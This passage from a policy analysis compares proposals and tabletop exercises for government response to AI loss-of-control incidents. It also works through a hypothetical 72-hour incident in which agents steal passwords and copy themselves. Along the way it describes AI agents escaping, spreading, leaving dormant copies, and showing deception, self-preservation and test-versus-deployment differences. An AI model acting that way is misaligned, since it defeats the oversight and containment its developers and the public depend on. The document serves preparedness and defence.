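Several research proposals go further than NIST and consider what a government should do. Most concentrate on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines this as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It finds that detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking,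 and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The report recommends that governments agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, track large computing resources and consider requiring companies to report incidents. It also recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible ways to contain their systems.

Wasil and colleagues give the federal government a larger part in detection. They want it to monitor and predict AI progress so that it can identify national security threats before an incident. They also want officials to prepare for both likely and worst cases, as counter-terrorism planners do.

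Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the strictest legal duties. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident, and the government would coordinate containment. Ortega draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where companies already expect officials to be involved after an accident. The regime would apply to deployed systems, so an escape during an internal test, like the one in July, might fall outside it.

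### Gruetzemacher's classes of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses an AI system that is already outside anyone's control, a stage these proposals mostly don't cover. Gruetzemacher considers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He has no response plan for the impossible cases, and recommends making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over so that fewer cases become impossible.

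He divides the rest into two types. In an adversarial case, the system is deliberately working against human control and will adapt to whatever responders do, so officials need a series of increasingly severe steps. In an accidental case, the danger comes from how systems interact, such as trading agents that drain a market faster than anyone can intervene. Automatic circuit breakers suit these cases because the danger ends once something breaks the connection. He sets out three classes of response for each type:

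| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
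| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse | Shutdowns in several countries and cutting the links between their infrastructure |

Containment is only the first part of the response. A contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines, and Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they restore power or networks. Otherwise the emergency could start again. The SolarWinds directive similarly barred agencies from reconnecting compromised machines without consulting CISA.

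His comparison of circuit breakers with stock market halts and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants is less convincing. An exchange can halt its own trading, and a plant's operators can shut down their own reactor, but an AI agent may be running on several companies' servers. Each company would need its own circuit breaker and a reason to use it. His division into adversarial and accidental cases, which he accepts can overlap, could also be hard to apply on the first night, when responders don't know whether the system is resisting them or malfunctioning.

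### Capability-based planning

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, doubt that governments can predict which AI emergency they will face. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Their method asks what a government would need to be able to do across many different emergencies:

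1. Planners choose scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. In each group they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations.
2. They list government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model.
3. For every pairing of a capability and a scenario, they judge whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.
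4. They pick capabilities according to the government's aims. A cautious government might count the scenarios where a capability is at least moderately effective and its side effects are no worse than moderate.

In a small trial, bringing institutions together and acting with other countries ranked near the top under almost every aim. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. Bringing institutions together met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed models. If a larger study found the same, it would suggest that a group like the Cyber UCG would be useful in most AI emergencies but would rarely end one.

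The trial also found that governments could draw on existing institutions for some cyber and biological emergencies, but much less for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were indispensable, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on these results because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two people rating each one.

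### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | How officials learn of it | What triggers a response | Who leads | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Developers' monitoring, with more outside checks | Thresholds that still need agreement | Developers and governments share the work | Mostly developers' own containment measures |
| Wasil and colleagues | Federal monitoring of AI progress and threats | A time-sensitive threat to national security | The federal government | Response plans written beforehand |
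| Ortega | A report within 24 hours | A legal definition of an incident | A government agency | Government-coordinated containment |
| Gruetzemacher | Outside his scope | Three classes of severity | Officials with national security authority, or automatic systems | Anything from isolating one system to cutting off power |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Planners work it out for each scenario | Planners test many scenarios | Planners work it out for each scenario | Planners identify the powers that would help most |

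The sharpest disagreement is over detection. Somani and colleagues write that late detection could make containment useless, because the AI system might already control too many resources. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. That is a reasonable aim for backup power or food supplies, which help whatever has gone wrong, but it is much harder to achieve with a kill switch, which can't be used until the problem is detected.

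The plans also differ on how much authority the government needs. Ortega's agency would need a statute, while most of what Somani and colleagues recommend could begin with cooperation. Gruetzemacher's Class 2 would require far more authority than either, because it involves shutting down the power grid, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment. He expects officials to authorize a shutdown more readily if the country has prepared for the side effects. That preparation would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so it is easier to justify than the shutdown itself.

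None of the proposals is based on a tested response to a real loss of control. Somani and colleagues cite research in which models showed deception and self-preservation, but this is more evidence of the danger than of how to contain it. Gruetzemacher and Ortega reason mostly from other fields, and Wasil and colleagues from scenarios they chose. The July intrusion only partly supports Ortega's concern about late notification, because OpenAI's main delay was in detecting what its agents had done.

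### RAND's American exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee.

The first half of the exercise began after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and the government did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had acted on their own, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

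The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to close off networks. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a way to trace AI attacks much faster. In the meantime, they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening defenses around critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

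All four groups doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which ones they could disconnect safely or how to reach all the companies involved. Participants also noted that most experts who could analyze a rogue model work for AI companies, so the government might need an arrangement to borrow them.

One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet systems officials would use to coordinate. In that case, JCDC's Slack channels, which companies found useful during Log4j, would be a poor place to plan a response. Secure backup communications would be fairly cheap compared with most of what participants asked for, and would also help in a major cyberattack.

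These results show what informed people thought they lacked, but not whether the missing tools would have worked. Of the 50 places in the four sessions, 33 went to analysts from RAND and other research organizations and 17 to current or former government officials. RAND invited officials from several departments, but Homeland Security is not on its list, so participants may not have known everything CISA could do. RAND also deliberately chose an extreme scenario. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better tracing or stronger infrastructure, which would better test whether those investments help.

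### Time lost in Europe without agreed thresholds

RAND later ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks.

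Officials had not agreed on when a rise in attacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. They could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

These exercises are designed for discussion, so they can't show how many hours a real government would lose. But something similar happened at OpenAI, where staff let the June test continue partly because they had no category that fit the agents' behavior. If they had agreed on a threshold beforehand, they might have stopped the test before the break-in.

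### What a useful threshold would measure

A threshold based on deaths or damage would often be met too late. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for involving other countries. It also proposes involving them immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, after a few kinds of events, including the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

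Thresholds can also cause delays. Mengesha and colleagues note that people may disagree about whether an event has crossed one, and that AI developers' published thresholds differ. The cyber severity scale uses words such as "significant", which make such disagreements more likely. Officials could probably settle a factual question much faster, such as whether an agent is running anywhere its developer can't stop it.

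Crossing the threshold would also need to trigger a response. An immediate call between the developer, CISA and the cloud providers would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false, so officials could set a low threshold for it. Shutting down a model that hospitals depend on should require better evidence, and therefore a separate, higher threshold.

### Who may command in China

In China, officials would have less need to persuade companies, because the country's general emergency law requires companies to obey the government's emergency orders. Under that law, the government takes command at the appropriate level, from the county up to the State Council, the national cabinet. A separate cybersecurity law lets the authorities restrict network communications in part of the country during a serious public security emergency, if the State Council approves. China's national emergency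 plan covers AI security incidents, and in September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide on responding to emergencies in generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

A Cyber UCG has no comparable power over a company. Even with their powers, Chinese officials would need to find out which model was responsible and where it was running, and a company that feared punishment might be slow to tell them. China does not appear to have used these powers in an AI emergency yet, so how well they would work is unknown.

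### A 72-hour example

Suppose a large California developer sells an AI agent that maintains companies' software. The developer runs the agent on servers it rents from a cloud provider, Cloud A. A second provider, Cloud B, runs a licensed copy of the agent's model for its own customers.

At 6 p.m. on Friday, December 4, 2026, the developer sends out a faulty update through both clouds. Some agents start taking administrators' passwords and using them to launch extra copies of themselves, which overload customers' systems. Nobody told the agents to do this, and there is no attacker.

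| Hour | What happens | What existing bodies can do | Order that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's monitoring flags unusual activity | The developer can investigate or call CISA | An order to warn customers |
| 4 | A bank's payments slow down, and it reports a suspected intruder | The financial sector's ISAC can warn other banks | None yet, since nobody knows the cause |
| 9 | A hospital group loses access to its patient records | The FBI can investigate, and CISA can offer technical help | None yet |
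| 14 | An electricity company finds the agent using a stolen password | CISA can connect the three reports and call the developer | An order to hand over the agent's logs at once |
| 18 | The developer stops the agents on Cloud A, but Cloud B wants more proof | Agencies can ask for a Cyber UCG and invite the companies to join | An order to Cloud B to stop its copy |
| 24 | The agent turns up in two federal departments | CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect it | The same order for private companies |
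| 36 | Cloud B still hasn't acted, and hospitals are turning patients away | The Justice Department can ask a federal judge for an emergency order | An order that takes effect without a lawsuit |
| 48 | Cloud B stops the agents | CISA can help customers look for leftover copies and stolen passwords | An order to customers to search their systems |
| 72 | The developer wants to restart the agents with a new update | CISA can advise it to wait | An order to keep them off until someone has checked the fix |

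For the first 14 hours, nobody outside the developer sees the whole problem. The bank, the hospitals and the electricity company each report to a different place, and each has reason to think it is dealing with an ordinary intruder. The developer could see the pattern at hour 0, but no federal law requires it to tell them. California probably wouldn't receive a report that weekend either, unless the developer concluded that the agents had injured someone or deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

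By hour 18 a Cyber UCG would be justified, because patients in several cities are at risk. The group could bring the developer and both cloud providers onto the same call, which might well be enough. Cloud B has good reasons to cooperate, but it has hundreds of other customers using the model without trouble, some of them hospitals. The 2015 Sharing Act, in force until December 11, would protect Cloud B from liability for sharing technical details of the threat, but not for cutting off those customers by mistake. Cloud B's lawyers might take until Sunday to agree, even though nobody is defying the government.

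Sector regulators could fill part of the gap. The bank's regulator could tell it to disconnect the agent. The Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders to the electricity industry after the president declares a grid security emergency, but for an electronic threat the law generally requires a malicious act, and this agent has no malicious person behind it. Hospitals have no single regulator that could order all of them to disconnect overnight. Even if every regulator acted, Cloud B's copy would keep running.

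The Justice Department's request to a judge at hour 36 is the most promising way to bind Cloud B. The government would probably have to sue Cloud B as well as the developer, because an order against the developer would not clearly require an independent provider to switch off its own licensed copy. It would also need a legal claim against a company that neither built the agent nor knew what it would do, and a judge might have more difficulty with that claim than with the technical evidence.

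The restart at hour 72 would be easy to overlook because the outage would be over. If the agents left working passwords or copies of themselves on customers' machines, a new update could start the trouble again. Under the October practices, the developer is supposed to verify its containment before restarting, and most developers probably would. But the developer would be judging its own repair on Monday evening, while customers were demanding their service back.

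### If the developer had released the model openly

If the developer had published the model's weights months earlier, anyone could have downloaded the files and run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer, which would have no way to shut those copies down. An order could make the developer take the files off its website and stop further updates, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

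In the second half of RAND's European exercise, a competing open model appeared with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. Officials had found some ways to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first half, but Shamir and colleagues report that these no longer worked. Users can also retrain an open model to remove whatever safeguards it has. Somani and colleagues add that open models make early detection harder because people can modify and use them with little oversight.

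If it had the power, the government could order more companies to act. Hosting sites could remove the files, and large cloud providers could look for customers running the model. But a changed and renamed copy would be hard to recognize, and a company or criminal with its own computers would not need a cloud provider. Copies abroad would be outside American jurisdiction. The number of models would also make copies harder to find, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

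If open models soon caught up, restricting closed ones would therefore help only temporarily. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. The gap had narrowed by the time the paper appeared. A few months could still be valuable if companies used them to fix the weaknesses the closed model had found.

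Banning open models would also remove tools that are useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used one to analyze the July intrusion after commercial models refused its requests, and a hospital could keep running an open model on its own servers while a developer's service was shut down.

With an open model, responders would have to focus on the machines under attack. CISA could publish signs of the agent's activity, companies could cancel stolen passwords and fix the flaws it was using, and the FBI could ask a court for permission to remove malicious copies where it had evidence of a crime. These ordinary methods of cyber incident response could limit the damage even if nobody found every copy of the model.
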